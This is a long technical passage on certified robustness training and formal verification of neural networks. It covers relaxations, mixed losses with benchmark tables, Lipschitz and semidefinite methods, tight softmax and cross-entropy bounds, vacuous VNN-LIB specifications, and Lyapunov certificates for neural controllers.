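If jumps and bends in the loss cause the problem, removing them should let the tighter relaxations train better networks. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. Averaging turns a jump into a ramp and flattens narrow dips. The effect depends on the size of the random changes. On a three-layer network, a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

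One way to train on the averaged loss without computing gradients is to try pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and compare the resulting losses. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 36.72% to 38.95% and lowered that of interval training from 37.69% to 34.09%, so DeepPoly's new result was better than both interval results. At ε = 8/255, DeepPoly trained this way reached only 22.19%, compared with 25.72% for intervals with ordinary gradients. Balauca and colleagues think that training at large radii requires the stronger restraint that intervals place on the weights, and they leave open whether the paradox has other causes.

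The random comparisons take too much compute for larger networks, so for those they averaged ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised DeepPoly from 53.16% to 54.91%. This is weaker evidence about jumps, because gradients don't measure their size. In the one-weight example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, however large the drop. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly beat plain intervals on this network, 53.16% to 45.36%. The paradox is therefore only a tendency, and it is strongest at large radii.

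### What each relaxation can certify at all

A tighter relaxation is worth using only if there are better networks that training with it could find. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which of these functions can be computed by some ReLU network for which the relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box.

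With one input, intervals can handle every function that only rises or only falls, but they fail on 1 − |x|, the earlier three-point example, where their lower limit on [−r, r] was 1 − 2r instead of 1 − r. Linear relaxations have no difficulty with it:

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≥ 1 − (x + r)/2 − (−x + r)/2 = 1 − r

Baader and colleagues prove that, for every convex piecewise-linear function of one input, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can each compute exact bounds for some ReLU network that encodes it. The triangle relaxation can do so for exponentially more networks, which should make a suitable one easier to find.

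With two inputs, none of these methods gives exact bounds for max(x, y). For the network above, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, the same as CROWN. The theorem is much stronger than this example. No finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) gets exact bounds from any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

A multi-neuron relaxation avoids this by bounding several neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) demonstrates this on the same network. The first layer passes on both h = x − y and y. Since x is at most 1, h is at most 1 − y, and so is z = ReLU(h). Hence y + z ≤ 1, which is exact. The triangle relaxation misses this bound because it relates z only to h.

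But the same paper proves that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete too. In its example, the first part of a network can output points in a triangle near the origin or along two axes, but not (1, 1). The second part computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value on the reachable points is 1. Any convex region containing those points must also contain (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the relaxation returns a lower bound of at most 0. The error can be made arbitrarily large, and relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, have the same weakness. Rewriting the network can always make the bounds exact, but the construction in the proof uses the network's exact minimum and maximum, so it can't be used to find them.

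These theorems show that tighter relaxations can certify more functions exactly, which makes it harder to explain the paradox by a lack of good networks. They give little indication of how much accuracy is at stake in practice, because interval-friendly networks can approximate any continuous function and the theorems don't cover how large a network has to be or whether training can find it.

### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

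The most successful recent methods keep intervals in the loss but reduce their influence by combining an interval bound, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with an attack, which underestimates it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss without leaving the permitted region.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses the term "expressive" for a loss with a setting α that moves it continuously upward from the attack loss at α = 0 to the interval loss at α = 1. Suppose there are two classes, an attack reduces the margin to 1, and intervals prove only that it is at least −7. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the attack loss is 0.31 and the interval loss is 7.00. At α = 0.1 the main ways of mixing them give:

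- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 7.00 = 0.98.
- CC-IBP averages the margins first, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−7) = 0.2 and a loss of 0.60.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: 0.31^0.9 × 7.00^0.1 = 0.43.

SABR's small box, drawn around the attack's result, has a similar effect. TAPS instead splits the network, using intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. SABR's loss and the other mixtures are not sound bounds.

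(The mixture has uses without certificates too. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that a suitably tuned Exp-IBP loss can prevent a known failure of cheap adversarial training, in which a network resists the one-step attack used in training but loses almost all resistance to stronger attacks.)

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared these methods with the same code, network and verifier, tuned each one systematically, and corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalization. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The last row is De Palma's CC-Dist (2026), which extends CC-IBP by penalizing the network when its internal features differ from those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network.

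| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
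| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |

The CC-Dist results come from separate experiments with a different verifier and a shorter time limit, so small differences in certified accuracy mean little. CC-Dist's gain in standard accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is too large to dismiss, and De Palma also measured a gain of about 2.5 points over CC-IBP on that dataset under identical conditions.

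The mixed losses improve a great deal on plain intervals at the smaller radii, but at 8/255 they add several points of standard accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. Tuning the older methods properly also reduced the lead of the newer ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best recent method's reported advantage over IBP fell from an 8.15% reduction in certified error to 2.48%.

Adversarially trained networks may be robust despite the "about 0" in the first row. In De Palma's experiments at 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 73.26% of the test images for the teacher and 70.71% for the student. Yet the verifier certified the teacher on only 1.2% of the first 500 images, compared with 64.4% for the student. Many of the teacher's predictions may well be robust, but its bounds are too loose to prove this in the time allowed.

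The failures also overlap. At ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images could not be certified for any of CTBENCH's six certified networks. If the networks failed independently, there would be practically no such images, so some inputs seem to be hard for every current method.

Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by single rows of a results table, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so they mapped the whole trade-off. At small radii, SABR was best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best when standard accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set. Choosing them on separate images gave a worse trade-off for every method.

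### Lipschitz constants

A different kind of bound limits how fast the output of the whole network can change, without bounding individual neurons. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than Kr. Distance here usually means straight-line distance, written ℓ2, whereas the input changes considered so far are limited in each coordinate separately, which is written ℓ∞.

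A layer's constant is its norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a valid constant for the network. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times as much as the vector of logits, so a margin m certifies the radius:

r = m/(√2 K)

Ten layers of norm 2 give K = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A margin of 5 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0035, which is less than one brightness step (1/255) in one colour channel of one pixel.

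The product of the layer norms can be far too large because the layers may stretch different directions. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, both have norm 2 but together they change nothing. Ten such layers in alternation have a true Lipschitz constant of 1, with which the same margin would certify a radius of about 3.5. The product can also be numerically unstable, and with 128 layers of norm 2 it overflows single precision. Summing the logarithms of the norms avoids the overflow, but the certificate is still trivial.

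As with intervals, scaling the weights down doesn't help, since it reduces the margin and the constant by the same factor. What does help is to build every layer so that it can't stretch anything and shrinks as little as possible. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, have norm 1, and so does any product of them. One way to guarantee orthogonality throughout training is to store an unrestricted matrix B, compute A = B − Bᵀ, and use this as the layer's weight matrix:

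W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The inverse always exists, because I + A never shrinks a vector, and it is numerically well behaved unless A is very large. ReLU doesn't suit these layers well, since it shortens the vector by setting negative coordinates to zero. Designers often use an activation that sorts pairs of numbers instead, which only rearranges them.

Power iteration, the standard method for estimating the norm of an ordinary layer, repeatedly applies the layer's matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it and may make the certificate false.

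Certificates for ℓ2 convert poorly to ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image by √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, in ℓ2. Some layers are designed for ℓ∞ directly, such as those built from ℓ∞-distance neurons. Each neuron outputs the largest difference between any input and its corresponding weight, plus an offset. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, and a margin of m certifies an ℓ∞ radius of m/2. Training is difficult because the gradient reaches only the weight with the largest difference. A common remedy replaces the maximum with a smoother formula, the sum of the pth powers of the differences raised to the power 1/p, and increases p during training. With p = 1,000, a difference of 2 overflows single precision unless the program first divides all the differences by the largest one.

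De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than ReLU networks with convex relaxations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting. The newer losses have also gained least at this radius.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations go the other way and spend much more computation on relations between neurons. They start from an exact description of the ReLU:

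z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z² = zh

The products make this hard to solve. The relaxation replaces each product of two quantities with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. If they were true products, the matrix would have rank 1. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex.

For max(x, y), with the input limits written as x² ≤ x and y² ≤ y, the resulting upper bound is t = (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. A single identity proves it:

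t − (y + z) = [(x − z − ½)² + (y + z − t)² + (x − x²) + (y − y²)]/√2

It holds whenever z² = z(x − y), and no term on the right-hand side can be negative. On this network, then, intervals give an upper bound of 2, the triangle relaxation gives 1.5 and the semidefinite relaxation gives 1.21, while the true maximum is 1.

The method's computational demands limit it to small networks, as Jovanović and colleagues note. A matrix for 10,000 neurons has 100 million entries. The standard solvers, interior-point methods, also solve a system of linear equations at every step, with one equation per constraint. With 100,000 constraints, storing that system in 64-bit numbers takes 80 gigabytes.

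The systems also become harder to solve accurately as the solver approaches the answer. Interior-point methods reduce a parameter μ toward zero, and the condition number, which measures how strongly a system amplifies errors, can grow in proportion to 1/μ². At μ = 10⁻⁸ that is 10¹⁶, about the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The encoding can make this worse. If a ReLU is always off, the constraints force z² = 0, so every permitted matrix has a row of zeros, and none has the strictly positive eigenvalues that the solver needs. Deleting the neuron fixes this problem.

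An approximate answer can still give a sound bound. The solver also produces a second matrix that serves as the proof, which should have no negative eigenvalues either. If its smallest eigenvalue is −η, adding ηT to the upper bound makes it valid again, where T is an upper limit on the sum of the first matrix's diagonal entries. Those entries are the squared neuron values and a single 1. For 10,000 neurons with values up to 100, T is about 10⁸, so an error of η = 10⁻⁶ adds 100 to the bound, which would make almost any certificate trivial. If the encoding first rescales every neuron to values of at most 1, the same η adds only 0.01.

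## Encoding the property and the loss at the output

A certificate depends on comparisons between logits, and training needs a loss computed from them. Both calculations use the same quantity more than once, so interval arithmetic can give loose bounds at the last step, as it does for x − x, even if the bounds on each logit are exact.

### Bounding the margin directly

Suppose the last hidden layer outputs a single number h between 0 and 10, and the two logits are z₁ = h and z₂ = h − 1. The first logit is always larger by exactly 1. Bounding the logits separately gives z₁ in [0, 10] and z₂ in [−1, 9], so the lower bound on the margin z₁ − z₂ is 0 − 9 = −9. A verifier that uses this bound returns "unknown", even though the predicted class never changes.

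The last layer is linear, so the difference between two logits is also a linear function of the layer's inputs x. If logit i has weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ, the margin of the true class y over a rival k is:

z_y − z_k = (w_y − w_k)·x + (b_y − b_k)

In the example, this is (1 − 1)h + 0 − (−1) = 1. The verifier subtracts the weights before it inserts any intervals, so h cancels. With K classes, it replaces the last layer with K − 1 such rows, one for each incorrect class. The merged layer depends on the true class, so it varies between images.

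Merging never makes the bound looser. An input with radius r adds |w_y − w_k|r to the radius of the merged margin and (|w_y| + |w_k|)r to the radius of the unmerged margin. These amounts are equal if the two weights have opposite signs, and the merged amount is smaller if they have the same sign. For independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, merging shrinks the radius by a factor of √2 on average. Merging can't recover dependencies that earlier layers have lost.

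Designers can add other properties to the network in the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with an aircraft taxiing controller whose output must stay close to a linear function of its inputs. The property format could not express this, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. The tightness of the resulting bounds depends on the bounding method. For example, if the hidden layers compute y = 2x for x in [0, 1] and the property concerns y − 2x, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2], while a linear relaxation gives exactly 0.

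In a power-grid benchmark, part of the network calculates how badly a predicted solution violates the grid's constraints, because the format has no sines or cosines. The verifier then has to bound these functions as well.

### A probability of 6.5

Softmax gives class c the probability:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (sum of e^(zᵢ) over all classes i)

The obvious lower bound divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the obvious upper bound does the opposite. With z₁ in [2, 4] and z₂ in [0, 3], these naive bounds on p₁ are:

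- lower: e²/(e⁴ + e³) = 0.099
- upper: e⁴/(e² + e⁰) = 6.5

A probability can't be 6.5. The formula sets z₁ to 4 in the numerator and to 2 in the denominator, although it is the same number. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues use one value of z₁ in both places:

- lower: e²/(e² + e³) = 0.269
- upper: e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982

The proof uses monotonicity. Let B be the sum of the other classes' exponentials, which is positive. Then:

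p_c = e^(z_c)/(e^(z_c) + B) = 1 − B/(e^(z_c) + B)

Raising z_c makes the last fraction smaller, so p_c rises. Raising any other logit increases B, so p_c falls. From any permitted set of logits, lowering z_c to the bottom of its interval and raising every other logit to the top of its own therefore never increases p_c, so the resulting probability is a valid lower bound. The final set of logits is itself permitted, so no higher lower bound would be valid. The same argument in reverse gives the upper bound.

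Capping the naive upper bound at 1 would remove the impossible value but leave the lower bound at 0.099. Without the cap, the error also affects the gradient. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is p_c − 1. If class 1 is the true class, the tight bounds place this gradient between −0.731 and −0.018, so a gradient descent step raises z₁ for every permitted input. The naive bounds place it between −0.901 and 5.5, which allows updates in the wrong direction more than seven times as large as any real update.

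Softmax can also be written in terms of differences, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, do:

p_c = 1/(1 + sum of e^(zᵢ − z_c) over all i ≠ c)

Here plain interval arithmetic gives the tight bounds. In the example, z₂ − z₁ lies in [−4, 1], so p₁ lies between 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 and 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982.

Here, "tight" means tight for logits that vary independently. If the logits are h and h − 1, p₁ is always 0.731, but bounding each logit separately only places p₁ between 0.0001 and 0.99998. The merged last layer gives a logit difference of exactly −1, from which the formula above gives 0.731.

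### Choosing the shifts

Softmax can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic once a logit passes about 88, and the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero. The earlier remedy, dividing the numerator and denominator by the largest exponential, is equivalent to subtracting the largest logit from every logit, and it keeps the denominator at 1 or more.

With intervals, the numerator and denominator may use different values of the same logit, and one shift may not suit both. Suppose both logits lie in [0, 200] and the program subtracts 200 everywhere. The naive upper bound becomes:

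e⁰/(e⁻²⁰⁰ + e⁻²⁰⁰)

Both terms in the denominator round to zero, so the program divides 1 by 0. No other shift would help, because the exact value of the naive bound is about 4 × 10⁸⁶, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸.

Lorenz and colleagues combine the tight formula with a separate shift for each bound. If logit i lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the shifts are:

- for the lower bound: a = the largest of l_c and every uᵢ with i ≠ c
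- for the upper bound: b = the largest of u_c and every lᵢ with i ≠ c

Each shift is the largest logit value that its own bound uses, so each denominator contains a term equal to 1. For the two logits in [0, 200], the results are 0 and 1, which are finite and correct but trivial.

In this symmetric case both shifts are 200, so the tight formula would also have worked with a single shift. A single shift would fail if the first logit were in [0, 10] and the second in [0, 200]. The upper bound on p₁ is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁰), or 0.99995. Subtracting 200 from the exponents makes every term underflow to zero, so the program computes 0/0 and returns "not a number". The correct shift is b = 10, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰).

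### Cross-entropy for many classes and for two

Cross-entropy is −log p_c, where c is the true class. Computing the probability first and then its logarithm causes another failure. In the [0, 200] example the lower bound on p_c has rounded to 0, so the loss would be infinite. Lorenz and colleagues therefore bound the logarithm of softmax in one operation:

- lower: (l_c − a) − log(e^(l_c − a) + sum of e^(uᵢ − a) over i ≠ c)
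- upper: (u_c − b) − log(e^(u_c − b) + sum of e^(lᵢ − b) over i ≠ c)

The logarithm is increasing, so the monotonicity proof still applies and these bounds are also tight for independent logits. With both logits in [0, 200], the lower bound on the log-probability is −200, so the loss is at most 200, which is finite and exact to within rounding. For the earlier logits in [2, 4] and [0, 3], the loss lies between 0.018 and 1.313. The naive probabilities would put it between −1.87 and 2.31, although cross-entropy is never negative.

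The merged last layer helps here too, because cross-entropy depends only on the margins:

−log p_c = log(1 + sum of e^(−(z_c − zᵢ)) over i ≠ c)

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss by inserting the lower bounds on the margins into the loss. For the logits h and h − 1, this gives the exact value, 0.313, while bounding each logit separately gives 9.0. Training on the looser bound would heavily penalize the network for a mistake it can't make.

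With two classes, a network often has a single logit z, and the probability of class 1 is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a label y of 0 or 1, the binary loss is:

J(z, y) = z − zy + log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

To avoid overflow, the program sets s to the larger of −z and 0 and computes:

J(z, y) = z − zy + s + log(e⁻ˢ + e^(−z − s))

This loss rises with z if y = 0 and falls if y = 1. For z in [l, u], its lower and upper bounds are therefore the smaller and larger of J(l, y) and J(u, y), with s calculated separately at each end. The main text of *FullCert* always puts J(l, y) first, which reverses the interval if y = 1, but the appendix has the correct version. For z in [−1, 4] and y = 1, the loss ranges from J(4, 1) = 0.018 to J(−1, 1) = 1.313.

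The program gets tighter bounds by evaluating the whole formula at each end than it would by applying interval rules term by term. For y = 0, the term-by-term method would add [−1, 4] to [0.018, 1.313] and give [−0.98, 5.31], while the true range is [0.31, 4.02]. The gradient, σ(z) − y, is simpler because it always increases with z and contains z only once.

### Why cross-entropy stays loose, and hinge loss need not

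Even when each class's probability has a tight bound, the gradient for the rest of the network can have a loose one. Take three logits that each lie in [0, 2]. Each probability lies between 0.063 and 0.787. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds all three logits with a weight of 1. Changing the neuron's output shifts all three logits equally, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so the gradient for this neuron is exactly 0. Backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, obtains it as:

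(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − 1

Adding the separate intervals gives a range from −0.81 to 1.36. Intervals cannot represent the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. A solver can impose this as a linear constraint, and Wei and colleagues list it among the basic constraints on softmax. Any dependence between the logits loosens the range further.

Hinge loss avoids the exponential. For a margin m it equals ReLU(1 − m), so the four constraints that describe a ReLU in a mixed-integer program also describe this loss exactly. Its slope is −δ, where δ is the binary variable in those constraints. At m = 1, both values of δ satisfy the constraints, but the training code uses only one. For several classes, the usual versions of the loss take the sum or the maximum of such terms, which a mixed-integer program can also represent exactly. Softmax is curved, so no finite set of linear constraints can describe it exactly,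 even with integer variables.

Similar substitutions are possible inside a network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) mentions earlier work on transformers (the architecture behind language models) that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax. The verification problem is then a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints.

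Hinge loss can give looser interval bounds on the slope than binary cross-entropy. If the margin lies in [0.9, 1.1], interval arithmetic bounds the slope of the hinge loss only to [−1, 0], while the slope of binary cross-entropy lies between −0.289 and −0.250, an interval about 25 times narrower. Hinge loss has an advantage only when the bounding method can use the exact encoding.

### Softmax in the hidden layers

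Transformers also use softmax in the attention mechanism of their hidden layers. For each token, attention computes scores for the other tokens, and softmax turns these scores into weights for averaging the tokens' information. A constant bound on each weight discards its relationship to the scores. Verifiers therefore tend to use bounds that are functions of the scores, for the same reason that they tend to use linear relaxations of ReLU instead of intervals.

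Wei and colleagues derive curved bounds of this kind. The lower bound must be convex and the upper bound concave so that a standard optimization method can use them. Wei and colleagues split softmax into simpler functions in two ways. The first computes a sum of exponentials and then takes its reciprocal. Earlier work on transformers replaced both steps with straight lines, but Wei and colleagues keep the curve wherever it bends in the permitted direction. The second computes the logarithm of softmax and then takes the exponential of the result.

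The difference is visible with two logits that each lie in [−1, 1]. When both are 0, the true probability of each class is 0.5, and the formulas give:

| Type of bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, through the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved, through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The earlier linear upper bound is worse than a constant at this point. Wei and colleagues also found this in simulations, where its average error was in some cases at least ten times that of the constant. They prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always at least as tight as the reciprocal one. For the lower bounds, they prove this only for two logits, and with more logits the order sometimes reverses.

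CROWN and similar methods can use only linear functions, so with these methods Wei and colleagues use the tangent to each curve at the middle of the box. This is still better than the earlier approach, because it replaces a curve with a line once instead of at every step. On a medium-sized attention network for MNIST, with each pixel changing by up to 6/256, the share of certified images rose from 11.0% to 46.0%. On a larger network it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. The gains were much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews, where the certified share rose from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest radius and did not change at the two smallest.

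The curved versions were slower and harder to solve. Wei and colleagues used them to bound how much changed inputs could worsen the probability estimates of a group of networks. The average time per MNIST image rose from 10.9 to about 92 seconds, using a general-purpose solver that they had not adapted to the problem. With one pair of valid bounds, the solver did not converge, and they had to substitute a tighter upper bound. The better bounds reduced the worst-case score only modestly, for example from 0.726 to 0.690 at a radius of 4/256. Lower scores are better, and the score without perturbation was 0.105.

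*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses the fact that a verifier often needs only one weighted sum of the softmax outputs, c₁p₁ + … + c_Kp_K, with known coefficients c. This sum is an average of the coefficients with weights e^(zᵢ). Let v be its smallest possible value. Giving more weight to a coefficient below v would lower the average further, so at the minimum every score zᵢ with a coefficient below v is at its upper limit. Likewise, every score with a coefficient above v is at its lower limit. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier therefore has to check only K + 1 cases instead of 2ᴷ combinations of endpoints.

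Take three scores in [0, 2] and the coefficients 0, 1 and 3. Setting the first 0, 1, 2 or 3 scores to their upper limits gives averages of 1.33, 0.43, 0.66 and 1.33, so the exact minimum is 0.43. Separate bounds on the probabilities would give 0.25. If all three coefficients are 1, all four cases give exactly 1, which recovers the fact that intervals lost in the gradient example. (During a certified training run the weights may also vary, so the coefficients are no longer fixed and the method doesn't apply directly.)

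Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method using only the coefficients and the score intervals can do better. On small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, at a radius of 0.03, their verifier certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for standard CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for CROWN. The remaining looseness comes from the other parts of the network and from relations between scores that the intervals don't capture.

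Their algorithm subtracts the largest upper limit from every score. This prevents overflow, but terms can still round to zero. If every lower limit is more than about 104 below the largest upper limit, the case with all scores at their lower limits becomes 0/0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Shifting each case separately would solve this, as it does in *FullCert*.

### Properties that every network satisfies

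A verifier can also return a correct and useless answer because of a mistake in the property. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) gives the standard form of a property for a network N:

for every x: if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ

Here φ describes the permitted inputs and ψ the required outputs. If no input satisfies φ, the statement is true for every network and every ψ. Suppose one line of a specification limits a pixel to [127, 129], on the scale from 0 to 255, and another limits the same pixel to [0, 1], because the network expects rescaled images. No pixel value meets both conditions. A sound and complete verifier will therefore report that the network is robust, and it would also verify a ψ that requires the network to always give the wrong answer.

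A contradiction leaves an empty set over which to minimize the margin, so the minimum is +∞ by convention and every property becomes provable. A trivial bound, by contrast, leaves the verifier at "unknown".

Engineers who verify hardware and software also call this vacuity, though they mean something different from a vacuous bound. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, uses the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds vacuously in a system that never sends a request. Formally, a system satisfies a rule vacuously if the rule is true and some part of it doesn't affect whether it is true. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues identified the problem and an efficient test for it in 2001, and commercial verification tools now routinely check for it.

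For a neural network, the simplest way to show that φ can be satisfied is to produce one input that satisfies it. The original, unchanged image should usually work. If φ is a box, checking that each lower limit is no greater than its upper limit is enough. For general linear constraints, a linear program can determine whether such an input exists. Another test is to run the verifier on the negation of ψ. If it can prove both ψ and its negation under φ, no input satisfies φ.

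The annual verification competition does not reward tools for detecting contradictions in a problem. Each tool receives a description of a counterexample, and a property counts as proved if the tool shows that nothing fits the description. A correct answer earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the description contradicts itself, no counterexample exists, so every tool that answered "proved" would earn the 10 points.

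Tolerances can have the opposite effect, as Ladner and colleagues explain. The conditions x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0.99999 contradict each other, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the value x = 1 satisfies both. Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another had a counterexample to it accepted. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy their constraints exactly. A counterexample whose outputs missed their constraints by at most 0.0001 still earned full points, to allow for rounding, but it no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property.

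### What VNN-LIB 2.0 makes precise

The competition's properties are written in VNN-LIB, a shared language that accompanies ONNX, a standard file format for networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. The first version also had no formal definition of what a query meant, and no way to state whether the numbers were exact or floating-point.

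Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 on December 14, 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version adds a grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of every query. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all its conditions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

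Each input and output now has a declared type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number. To avoid excluding the many verifiers that ignore rounding, Roy and colleagues also let a query declare the type "real", which permits exact reasoning and makes explicit that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

The new version also lets a query refer to several networks, or to several copies of one network. Previously, users had to merge the networks into one file, so the verifier checked a different file from the one in use. Copies are useful for properties such as monotonicity, where a larger input must never give a smaller output, but they bring back the problem of separate bounds. If a network computes f(x) = x, and its two copies receive x in [0, 10] and x + 1, separate bounds allow the second output to be 9 smaller than the first, although it is always 1 larger. The standard lets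 users declare two networks equal so that a verifier can transfer bounds between them, but the verifier must still track how the two inputs are related.

None of this rules out contradictory conditions. The type checker rejects a comparison that contains no variables, such as 0 ≤ 1, but it accepts x ≥ 1 together with x ≤ 0, which is an unsatisfiable query under the formal definition. Queries can now also constrain hidden neurons, which makes some contradictions harder to notice. Requiring the output of a ReLU to be at most −0.1 makes any query unsatisfiable, even if its input box is sensible. Checking whether any input meets a less obvious condition on hidden neurons can be as hard as verification itself.

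Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and four in the second track were available only in that format. Tools could handle most of the new versions and used the old ones when the new ones contained something they did not support. The organisers aim to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027.

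## Conditions with no slack: certifying neural controllers

When a classifier's true margin is well above zero, a slightly loose bound can still prove that the prediction won't change. Proofs about neural controllers often can't tolerate even slight looseness. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses an action, such as a torque. Its users want to know that the machine will settle at a chosen resting point, such as the pendulum upright and still. The standard condition for this holds with exact equality at the resting point, so any looseness there makes the proof fail.

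### A quantity that must keep falling

The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which acts as a measure of energy. Suppose the machine and its controller together move the state from x to f(x) at each step, and the resting point is x\*. Then V must satisfy:

V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x except x\*

Work on neural controllers often requires a minimum rate of fall, κ:

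V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% at every step. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the machine settles at x\*. A verifier tries to certify part of this region, usually the states inside a box at which V is below a threshold ρ. It must also show that the next state stays in the box.

At the resting point, f(x\*) = x\*, so V is 0 before and after the step, and both sides of the inequality are 0 for any choice of controller and V.

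### A box that never passes

If each step replaces x with x/2, and V = x², then the true change in V is x²/4 − x² = −3x²/4, which is negative everywhere except at 0.

On the box [0, h], interval arithmetic puts V in [0, h²] before the step and in [0, h²/4] after it. Subtracting the two intervals gives a worst change of:

h²/4 − 0 = +h²/4

This is the x − x problem again, because the bound uses x = h after the step and x = 0 before it. Branch and bound normally repairs such errors by splitting the box. Here, halving h divides the error by four but leaves it positive, so no amount of splitting certifies the box that contains 0. (In 32-bit arithmetic, h²/4 rounds to zero after about 75 halvings, and a verifier that ignores rounding would then accept the box for the wrong reason.)

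A linear relaxation reduces the error but does not remove it. On [0, h], x²/4 is at most hx/4, and x² is at least 2tx − t², its tangent at any point t. The best choice, t = h/8, gives an upper bound of +h²/64 on the change.

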